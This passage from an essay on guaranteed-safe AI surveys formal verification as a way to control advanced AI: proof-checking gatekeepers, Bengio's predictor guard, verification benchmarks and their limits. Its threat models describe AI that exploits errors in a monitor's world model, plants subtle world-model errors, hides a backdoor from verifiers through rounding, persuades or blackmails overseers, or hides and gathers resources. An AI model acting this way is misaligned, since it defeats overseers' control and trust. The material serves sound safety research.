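The three-part framework is older than the name "guaranteed-safe AI". In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) start from a model of the system S, a model of its environment E and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S satisfies Φ in E, and usually produces a counterexample if it does not. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the same question as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system and P is the property. Seshia and Wing both co-wrote the 2024 guaranteed-safe AI paper.

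This version is the closest to the military programs, and DARPA helped fund the work by Seshia and colleagues. Like engineers who assure whole vehicles, these researchers would state requirements for an entire car and monitor the underlying assumptions on the road. They are cautious about overapproximation, which the 2024 definition recommends where feasible. They expect that in rush-hour traffic, a model that allows for every possibility would produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless.

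Tegmark and Omohundro instead assume that some very capable AI systems will be hostile or will work for hostile people. They want important machines to take only actions that have been proved safe. Chips would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. "Provable contracts" in tamper-resistant hardware would control drones, factories and laboratory equipment in the same way.

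One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a dangerous sequence, the data center would not run uncertified software, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require its own proof. The attackers would have to defeat all of these barriers. But the scheme needs a global standard for powerful hardware, and a single factory that sold unprotected chips could undermine much of it.

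Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the most powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because large networks are too messy to verify. They argue that networks are good at learning, but that ordinary software can carry out what a network has learned just as efficiently. An AI system would examine a trained network, extract its algorithms and rewrite them as code with a proof. Alternatively, an AI system could turn its own knowledge into code, but they admit that this may require human-level AI. Some researchers think safety methods that arrive only then will come too late.

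Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's paper "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases the claim in its title partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. The paper argues that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find. This argument is valid only for violations that the mathematical model can represent. A proof may also exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

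### Bengio's bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio's version deals with uncertainty about the world model. The grid proof assumed that plants fail independently. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that this assumption is wrong, and that if it is, the coming cold spell has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a shortage. Averaged over both cases, the risk of a shortage is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. A more cautious guard would calculate the risk from the worst hypothesis that is still plausible, which gives 1 in 10.

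*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* derives bounds on the probability of a safety violation under the true hypothesis when several hypotheses fit the data and nobody knows which is true. A guard would compute these bounds for each situation while the AI system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models learned in this way at level 2, or at level 4 if they pass further checks.

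In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a "Scientist AI" that could act as such a guard. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes an AI with no goals and no memory that only estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements. When an untrusted agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the guard rejects it if the risk is too high. LawZero reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives the sum in Canadian dollars, which is still well above ARIA's £59 million.

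A guard of this kind is only as reliable as its predictor, and training might produce a predictor that has goals and biases its answers to reach them. The program's latest major paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), addresses this problem. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper provides a mathematical framework for AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Its theorems give upper bounds on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of a harmful event above a set threshold even with the guard in place.

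The guard compares the log-odds of harm from giving a prediction with the log-odds of harm from withholding it. If the odds of harm are 1 to 10,000 when the prediction is withheld and 1 to 5,000 when it is given, the log-odds rise by ln 2, or about 0.69. This exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so a guard with that threshold withholds the prediction. The calculation treats withholding as the safe alternative. The paper acknowledges that withholding can also carry risks, and that an agent needs a conservative default action when its proposal looks too dangerous.

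In ARIA's design, a small program can check the proof for each plan. The new theorems are about the training process, so a trained predictor's answers don't come with such proofs, and its user has to rely on the assumptions about training.

### What is new compared with the defense work

Guaranteed-safe AI borrows much from earlier work on vehicles, including the monitor and the backup controller. ARIA also cites DARPA's HACMS program as evidence that formally verified components can withstand sustained attacks on real systems.

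One difference is that the attacker may be the AI system itself, whereas HACMS protected vehicles from outside hackers. Black-Box Simplex tolerates even malicious commands, but only if its model is right, and a hostile controller can search for model errors that a faulty one would run into by accident. If the real wingman brakes less sharply than the model assumes, an ordinary controller may never fly close enough for this to matter. A hostile controller could head straight for states where braking no longer works but the monitor's model predicts that it will.

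The AI system may also be more capable than the people who oversee it. An Air Force engineer can judge whether a flight path makes sense, but perhaps nobody could judge a superhuman system's plan. People would then have to rely on the proof, the model and the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such systems to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want secure hardware to do the final check.

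Engineers and pilots chose the limits specified for the F-16, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications for AI to reflect how much risk society decides to accept. ARIA had an even larger political aim. It thought that rival developers and states might find it rational to wait for AI behind gatekeepers if that AI could become adequately safe within 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

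The biggest practical change is that AI would write most of the models and proofs. People wrote the ACAS Xu properties and the equations for the X-62A by hand, which would be far too slow for a power grid or an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a proof-writing AI could be fairly safe if it learned only mathematics and computer science and could act only on a theorem prover. An AI that writes world models can't be isolated in this way, because it has to know about the world. ARIA assumes in its 2026 plan that AI can help "without needing to be blindly trusted", but acknowledges that how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. If an AI system put a subtle error into the world model and the human auditors missed it, a dangerous plan could pass even a perfect checker.

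## The case against proof as a route to safe advanced AI

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI hope that audits, monitors and short plans will limit the harm from errors in the world model, but sceptics think such errors defeat the purpose of a proof. The sceptics generally like formal verification and want more verified software, but they doubt that it can deal with the worst dangers of advanced AI, because those dangers arise in parts of the world that nobody can model well enough for a proof.

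### The lander and its software

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proof alone cannot guarantee how a physical system will behave. A proof is a series of deductions from stated rules, so it applies to programs and equations, which consist entirely of rules and symbols. An engineer can prove that a set of equations describing a drone never leads to a crash, but only measurements can show that the physical drone matches the equations, and measurements leave room for error.

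Dickson also takes the lack of examples as evidence that proofs of safety in the physical world are far from practical. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money to its maker, whatever happens with AI. If such proofs were close to practical, some manufacturer would presumably offer one, but according to Dickson no engineered system in the physical world has one. Guardrails, the system that flew on the X-62A, comes fairly close, but its guarantee covers only a few flight limits and depends on the equations of motion being right.

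Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to verify that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. If that is right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 percent to 40 percent.

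This is a useful warning to anyone who takes "verified" to mean "safe". It doesn't show how far proof could go, because the laboratory never tried to verify the landing itself. Engineers who analyze closed loops do prove properties of modeled vehicles, and a model of a landing could include gusts of wind and a weak thruster. But as Dickson points out, such a proof would still be about the model.

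Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper, replied in early 2025 that this is a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. A proof can also put an upper limit on the probability of failure, or cover only a short period. It might show that a lander has less than a 5 percent chance of crashing as long as the wind stays within a certain range. That is better than an ordinary estimate because the limit follows from written assumptions that anyone can examine. But Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. Someone therefore still has to make the kind of estimate Dickson describes, of how likely the assumptions are to hold.

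Steve Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim that science lacks the necessary rules. He holds that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Another participant replied that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They use measurements to find approximations that work for one purpose, such as modeling optical fiber or friction, and then add large margins for whatever the approximations leave out. This account of engineering practice seems more accurate, and it suggests that world models derived from the laws of physics, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at level 4, are a long way off for most machines.

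Even a perfect model would not show that a proof applies to the particular machine someone is using. A buyer would need to know that the machine has the circuits the proof describes and no hidden backdoor, and the user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a system, but grants that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Rival states that wanted to check each other's AI would therefore need physical inspections as well as a proof checker.

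### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed-safe AI paper and declined an offer of co-authorship. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he spoke only for himself and argued, among other objections, that large networks have far too many weights to reason about (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). Ammann largely agrees, but says her approach doesn't require proofs about large networks.

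Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. Proponents replace the question "Is this system safe?" with "Does it meet the specification in the model?" The second question has a mathematical answer, but that answer is little evidence of safety until someone shows that the model is close enough to reality. He would rather have researchers do threat modeling directly, by listing what could go wrong and arguing why each possibility would or wouldn't be a problem.

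In the power grid example from the previous section, the proof took only a few lines once the model included the assumption that gas plants fail independently. A threat modeler would instead ask what could disable two plants at once, think of a cold spell, and look up what happened in past winters. That investigation does more than the proof to establish whether the grid is safe.

The proof matters more on a large grid, where nobody can work out by hand which of the many combinations of failures would cause a shortage. Ammann also repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' answer that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. She says it isn't clear that guaranteed-safe AI needs stronger assumptions than other approaches to safety, though she doesn't claim that it needs weaker ones.

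Hatfield-Dodds also considers the proposal that AI should write verified tools instead of acting in the world. He likes such tools but doesn't think they can replace work on AI safety. A user can turn a tool into an agent with only a simple loop, by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, running the commands and asking again.

Omohundro doesn't deny that this is easy, and says it is why robots, laboratories and servers need gatekeepers that reject commands that come without a proof. He concedes that a carefully restricted AI system protects nobody from other people's unrestricted ones, so the gatekeepers have to be nearly everywhere. He says the problem would be simpler if dangerous AI needed enormous data centers, which governments could regulate, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may be able to do harm.

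Hatfield-Dodds's other objection to tools is that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about having AI write verified programs, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems succeeded at 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and at 27 percent in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. The success rate for a related task in Dafny had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. These rates are probably higher now. But each programming task started from a formal specification, and nobody can write one for recognizing a red sedan, so the objection still applies to perception and conversation.

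### Closed domains and general AI

In response to Ammann's defense, Hatfield-Dodds accused advocates of guaranteed-safe AI of inconsistency. He wrote that they talk about closed, well-understood domains and exclude natural language when arguing that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He added that they present the approach as a complement to current safety practice while calling that practice irresponsible. He admitted that these statements often come from different people.

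In defending the approach, Ammann cites passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as evidence that it is workable. She argues for pursuing it because AI might manipulate people psychologically, copy itself to other computers or carry out its own research.

Ammann reconciles the two by limiting the approach to a band of capability, from systems that could help malicious people cause large-scale harm to systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles by thought alone. Engineers would contain an AI system in this band behind a gatekeeper, without trying to change its goals, and use it for tasks such as running power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what is safe. She expects that many narrow applications could still add up to a broad benefit.

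This answer is coherent, since a general AI system can work on a narrow task, but it gives up a lot. Another critic, with a background in program synthesis, asked how anyone could specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. He also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were used only for tasks with formal proofs. Neither question has an obvious answer. Companies already sell their most capable models as chatbots and general agents, and containing the copy that plans a power grid does not make the other copies safer.

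Some of Hatfield-Dodds's other remarks are less persuasive. He called guaranteed-safe AI vaporware less than a year after the paper appeared, which was early to expect working systems. He also argued that anyone who had a guarantee would not need run-time monitoring. That is true only of an unconditional guarantee, which none of the proofs in this field provide. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of the word "guaranteed", which implies more than the proofs establish.

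### Whether capable attackers make proof necessary

Omohundro argues, as in his paper with Tegmark, that sufficiently capable AI will find the weaknesses of complex systems that have no proof of safety, so any defense against such AI must include proof, however hard that is. He doesn't claim that proof makes safety easy, and he thinks critics have his argument backwards.

The risk that a capable attacker will find errors in unverified software is a strong reason to verify it. John Regehr's random tests found errors in every unverified compiler he tried, and such an attacker would search much more cleverly. But showing that unproved systems are in danger doesn't show that anyone can write a specification that covers the danger.

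A programmer who favors verified code gave an example of how a program that is perfectly secure against attack can still be used to attack something else. Engineers can already prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, and they may soon be able to prove that it does exactly what a complete specification requires. But the program could still send a series of ordinary requests to a stranger's old database server that together trigger an undiscovered bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including that system's unknown bugs.

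Omohundro replied that his aim is to protect infrastructure, so in his plan the database server would need its own proof. He also acknowledges that the AI and social levels of a system are harder to verify than its software and chips. He expects the transition to be dangerous, possibly deadly, and considers an AI system that hides and gathers resources a potentially huge problem. His solution requires all AI to run on one proven infrastructure, which is a far larger project than any defense program has attempted.

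*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed that AI should rebuild flawed software and hardware with proofs, and later do the same for contracts, voting and other social institutions. Wei Dai, who has worked on provable security in cryptography, responded to the part about social institutions. After decades of research, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to contain mistakes or use the wrong definition of "secure". He expects definitions for society to be harder to get right. For example, he asked whether a person's property rights are still secure if an AI system uses a convincing but false argument to persuade them to give up their goals.

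### A bet on an unpickable lock

One of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach", and he and Ben Goldhaber agreed on a bet:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for such a lock, the proof covers mechanical picking, and someone has made at least three consistent copies.
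- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, with the design available to them in advance. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail.
- If it is unclear whether anyone produced the locks, or if nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each man donates half his stake to charity.

The design must also allow at least a thousand different keys. The team behind LessWrong, the forum where they made the bet, settles disputes. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against $10,000, so he would break even with about a 9 percent chance of winning. He later wrote, without conceding, that his estimate of that chance had fallen below 10 percent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had.

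As of early December 2026, the first deadline is less than four weeks away and no qualifying lock appears to exist, so Hatfield-Dodds will very probably win. But he wins even if nobody tries to build the lock, so the bet is better evidence of how much effort people made than of whether such a lock is possible. Omohundro, who declined to bet, said that such projects should happen but did not predict that they would.

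The discussion of the terms may be more instructive than the result, because it shows people disagreeing about what a specification should include even for a lock, which is a very closed system. One person asked whether a custom-built device that opens the lock in an unexpected mechanical way counts as picking it, and assumed that a robot arm that takes the key from its owner's pocket does not. Another replied that finding a sound definition is a large part of the work, and that the arbiter should judge it afterwards. After Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a different lock, one with no formal proof, a reader commented that unpickable locks exist only if there is a limit on the attacker's effort.

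### Narrower claims and other uses for the money

Like Goldhaber, Quinn Dougherty has lowered his expectations. Dougherty, who wrote the newsletter *Progress in GSAI*, now regards proofs about the trained network itself as a nonstarter. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), he describes verification as one of several layers of defense, because a proof can't show that the specification fits the world. He then renamed the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), partly because the word "guarantee" doesn't suggest layers of defense. He still advocates formal methods, betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and he wants to use those proofs to confine it.

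Galois, a longtime DARPA contractor, sees specifications as the bottleneck. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that verifying a system with a good specification just takes a lot of work, but that most systems have no coherent specification at all. Galois spent several years formalizing the PDF format for DARPA, and the resulting specification matched neither the behavior of real PDF readers nor any agreed idea of correct behavior. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects engineers to verify every compiler quickly and then get stuck for lack of specifications.

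Dickson similarly expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and they were right. Any lack of progress is therefore increasingly likely to be due to the models and specifications rather than a shortage of proofs.

The sceptics still support some verification. Dickson wants verified code in power plants and water treatment facilities, but would seek protection against the most serious AI threats by other means. Hatfield-Dodds would extend current safety methods and combine experiments with proofs, using whatever works in practice. He regards safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around it, as do the engineers who assure whole vehicles. Dougherty thinks someone should fund an organization to help people work out what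 they want from a system and check that the specification expresses it.

Hatfield-Dodds's own tool, Hypothesis, may help with that last task. It does property-based testing, in which a programmer states something that should always be true, such as that sorting a list never changes its length, and the tool searches randomly generated inputs for counterexamples. In May 2026, researchers reported that this kind of testing was better than symbolic methods at finding faults in formal specifications written by language models.

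## Whether proof can keep up with the size of AI systems

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that large networks have too many weights for anyone to reason about, and Nora Ammann replied that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't need proofs about large networks. Both may be right, because the objection is about whether large networks can be verified and the reply is about whether they need to be. No one can currently verify anything like a frontier language model, so guaranteed-safe AI at that scale depends largely on whether Ammann is right.

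### What NP-completeness rules out

The paper that introduced Reluplex also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof converts 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give each condition one ReLU. For the condition above it is

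ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 0 if at least one of the three parts holds and 1 if none does. Let the output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that y1 = 1 exactly when every condition holds. A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output, y2, adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables x. This quantity is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, and a verifier that proves no such input exists has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

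A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could thus quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and thousands of scheduling and design problems that reduce to 3-SAT. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The theorem still allows for fast verification in many cases. It concerns the hardest networks, which may look nothing like trained ones, and methods that always reach an answer. A tool that sometimes gives up can be fast. The 2026 verification competition included 100 random puzzles encoded in much this way, with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them, given about 100 seconds for each.

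### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks in 2025. The competition grew to 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Average time limits ranged from about 20 seconds per problem on one benchmark to 20 minutes on another.

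Most of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an image or other input don't change the answer. Others require that a network's proposed power grid settings violate physical limits by no more than a set tolerance, or that a controller keeps a small simulated aircraft stable.

The 94 percent is not an estimate of how many real networks the tools could verify, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the problems and often remove those that are too easy. Individual benchmarks are more informative:

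| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all violations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

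The number of parameters is clearly a poor guide to difficulty. Five tools solved every lattice problem, although the largest of these networks has 67 million weights, because there are only two inputs and most of the weights are zero. The tools also did well on VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, where some of the problems change only a single pixel. But no tool proved a single property of the traffic-sign networks, and transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights defeated the winner in 77 cases. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result needs confirmation, because the benchmark contains few if any counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and the organizers rejected ten of ACT's answers elsewhere.)

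Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way, but the verifier α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Two of the classifiers differ mainly in width. The wider one labeled more test images correctly (85.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for the narrower one), but it had more timeouts (14.3 percent, compared with 6.6) and fewer images with a proof (60.3 percent, compared with 66.0). When the proofs had to cover larger changes to the image, width hardly affected the timeouts, but both classifiers labeled only about 57 percent of images correctly. Ordinary classifiers exceed 90 percent on the same images.

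### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). In each layer, components called attention heads update a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A head computes a score for each of those tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query from the token it is updating and a key from the other token. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

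Suppose a verifier knows only a range for each token's score and wants the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values. This minimum can always be reached with every score at the top or bottom of its range, which leaves 2^128 combinations for 128 tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) prove in *Vertex-Softmax* that checking 129 of them is enough. The verifier sorts the tokens from lowest value to highest, gives those before a cutoff their highest scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every cutoff.

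They tested this on small image classifiers that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. For pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that had a proof rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. When the classifier distinguished all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the product of the query and keys makes attention harder to verify than the softmax does. If the query is fixed, a computer can efficiently find the exact worst case for common kinds of input range. If the query and keys both vary, the problem becomes NP-hard with only two tokens. Ataei also proves that tools that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that may never occur together, which is also why interval arithmetic failed on the two-unit network.

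Ataei computed bounds for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. The bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from CROWN, a standard method. But each bound covers only small changes to the input of a single head, so it doesn't limit the model's output.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closer to handling language, and one is meant to recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of that sentence. The winner proved 418 of these properties and disproved 662. A successful proof covers only the classifier and its 4,000 weights, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

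Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove lower bounds on the probability that a whole language model will answer a given prompt harmfully, including for a model with 8 billion parameters. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. Their program explores the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. For example, if the model picks a certain first token with a probability of 1 in 100 and then a certain second token with a probability of 1 in 50, and those two tokens already make the text harmful, the total probability of harm is at least 1 in 5,000, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

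In one experiment, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the best ways to rob a bank. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, while the tree search proved that the probability of one was at least 1.3 in a million. Showing that the model is safe would require an upper limit on that probability, and the small sample gave a limit of only 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. More samples would lower the limit but not make it certain. Proving that harm is possible works for large models because one bad path is enough, whereas a proof of safety has to account for every path.

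Companies generally don't publish the size of their frontier models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger network in the vision-transformer benchmark. However, parameter count is a poor guide to how far away a proof is. The properties that would have to be proved are a better reason for pessimism, because nobody has proved that even a small language model will never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt.

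### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. A common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Take the unit

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

with x between 0 and 1. On paper y always equals x, but a computer that rounds after each step returns 0 for every x. If y were an alarm signal, someone could correctly prove that the alarm sounds whenever x exceeds 0.5, and on this computer it would never sound. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the same thing happens with 256 + 1.

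In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate the guarantees of real verifiers. They took image classifiers and a verifier that is exact in theory, and adjusted images until the verifier could only just certify them. They then found slightly altered images, within the certified range, that the running network misclassified. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor that rounding errors hid from the verifier. A tiny random change to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected that others were possible. An attacker who can choose the weights is therefore more dangerous than ordinary rounding, which matters only when a property barely holds.

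The competition's organizers have faced the same problem. They used to allow a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could offer a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. They now require the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run the network on it with fixed software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

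Verifiers can allow for rounding errors, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove a property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state their soundness theorem for exact arithmetic, but most of their experiments used rounded numbers. On a large model, the allowance would have to cover billions of operations, whose order can vary between runs.

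### Theorems about general AI

Some researchers argue that proof must fail for general AI on principle, however good the tools become. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- It is safe, meaning it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted, meaning people assume that it is safe.
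- It is an AGI, meaning that whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A is used to decide whether programs always stop. A program G runs A on G itself. If A outputs "G always stops", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops at once. If A is safe, it can't output "G always stops" because that would be false, so G does in fact stop. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G stops, even though A can never output that answer.

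The theorem is correct, but its definition of AGI is so strict that a system fails it by missing a single puzzle written about that system. A second system could report, without contradiction, that G stops. A gatekeeper that answers "don't know" about G could still approve plans for a power grid. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice, could allow all three properties at once.

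Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this to systems that rewrite themselves, arguing that no algorithm can always tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because one capable of auditing a general AI would itself be a general AI and need an auditor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time.

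These results apply to a verifier that must judge any program it is given, but engineers can choose which program to write. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, but a program that counts down from ten obviously does. The developers of CompCert were able to prove their compiler correct despite Rice's theorem because they designed it with that proof in mind. Melo and colleagues made a similar argument about AI in 2025, proposing systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking such a system gives no information about what it will become once it modifies itself.

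A gatekeeper could handle this by requiring a proof for every modification and keeping the old version if none arrives. It would sometimes reject a safe improvement, so the system would lose some generality, as Gumbau Mezquita's theorems imply, though they don't show how much it would lose in practice. For a network with fixed weights, each pass takes a fixed number of steps, so the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than undecidability.

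### Checking the answer instead of its author

A proof about the network may be unnecessary if its output can be checked directly. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, and the check takes the same effort regardless of the size of the model that found them. ARIA's gatekeeper would check plans in the same way, so the checker in the power grid example never examines the AI system's weights.

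The verification competition already works this way for half of its answers. A tool that reports a property is false must submit an input that violates the property, and the organizers check it by running the network on that input. They don't have to trust the tool, which matters because some of the tools are hard to trust. For example, two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write the code for Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

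Tools in the competition submit no evidence when they report that a property is true. SobolBox reports this when a search based on sampled points finds no violation, which its developer says is not a proof. It still received full marks on a benchmark derived from the TaxiNet studies. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually submit proofs that a separate program can check.

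Checking an AI system's outputs instead of the system itself makes the system's size irrelevant, but verification can still get harder in other ways. A short plan may need an enormous proof. The model of the world also has to cover everything the plan affects, which is manageable for three gas plants and much harder for a national economy. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day needs thousands of proofs, so the approach depends heavily on how much work each proof takes.

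### The falling cost of proof

For a long time, proving software correct took a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that DARPA's HACMS program later used in its vehicles. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that proving about 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken around 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods. They estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take about six person-years.

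AI has since made some large proofs much faster to write. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company published in September 2026. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. By comparison, a team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalize the odd order theorem, a part of that classification whose original proof was about 255 pages long.

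Days can't be compared directly with person-years because many agents worked at the same time, and the agents also had complete human proofs to follow. Even so, the comparison with Gonthier's project suggests that the labor needed for a computer-checked proof has fallen enormously. The rising success rates that Tegmark reported for AI-written Dafny programs in 2025 suggest that verified software is also getting easier to produce, but those were small programming tasks rather than whole kernels.

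A famous theorem is the most favorable case for this kind of work. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what this means, and the meaning won't change. The agents can try a step thousands of times, using the checker to see whether each attempt works. If a published argument contains an error, they can look for another proof of the same statement.

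The statement to be proved is rarely as fixed for software. If a program has a bug, it can't be proved correct until somebody changes it. Klein and colleagues found well over a hundred defects in seL4's C code while trying to prove it correct. Somebody also has to write the statement for the agents to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but seL4's top-level specification is about 4,900 lines, and a mistake in any of them could have led to a valid proof that the kernel meets the wrong specification.

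## Whether dangerous failures can be specified in advance

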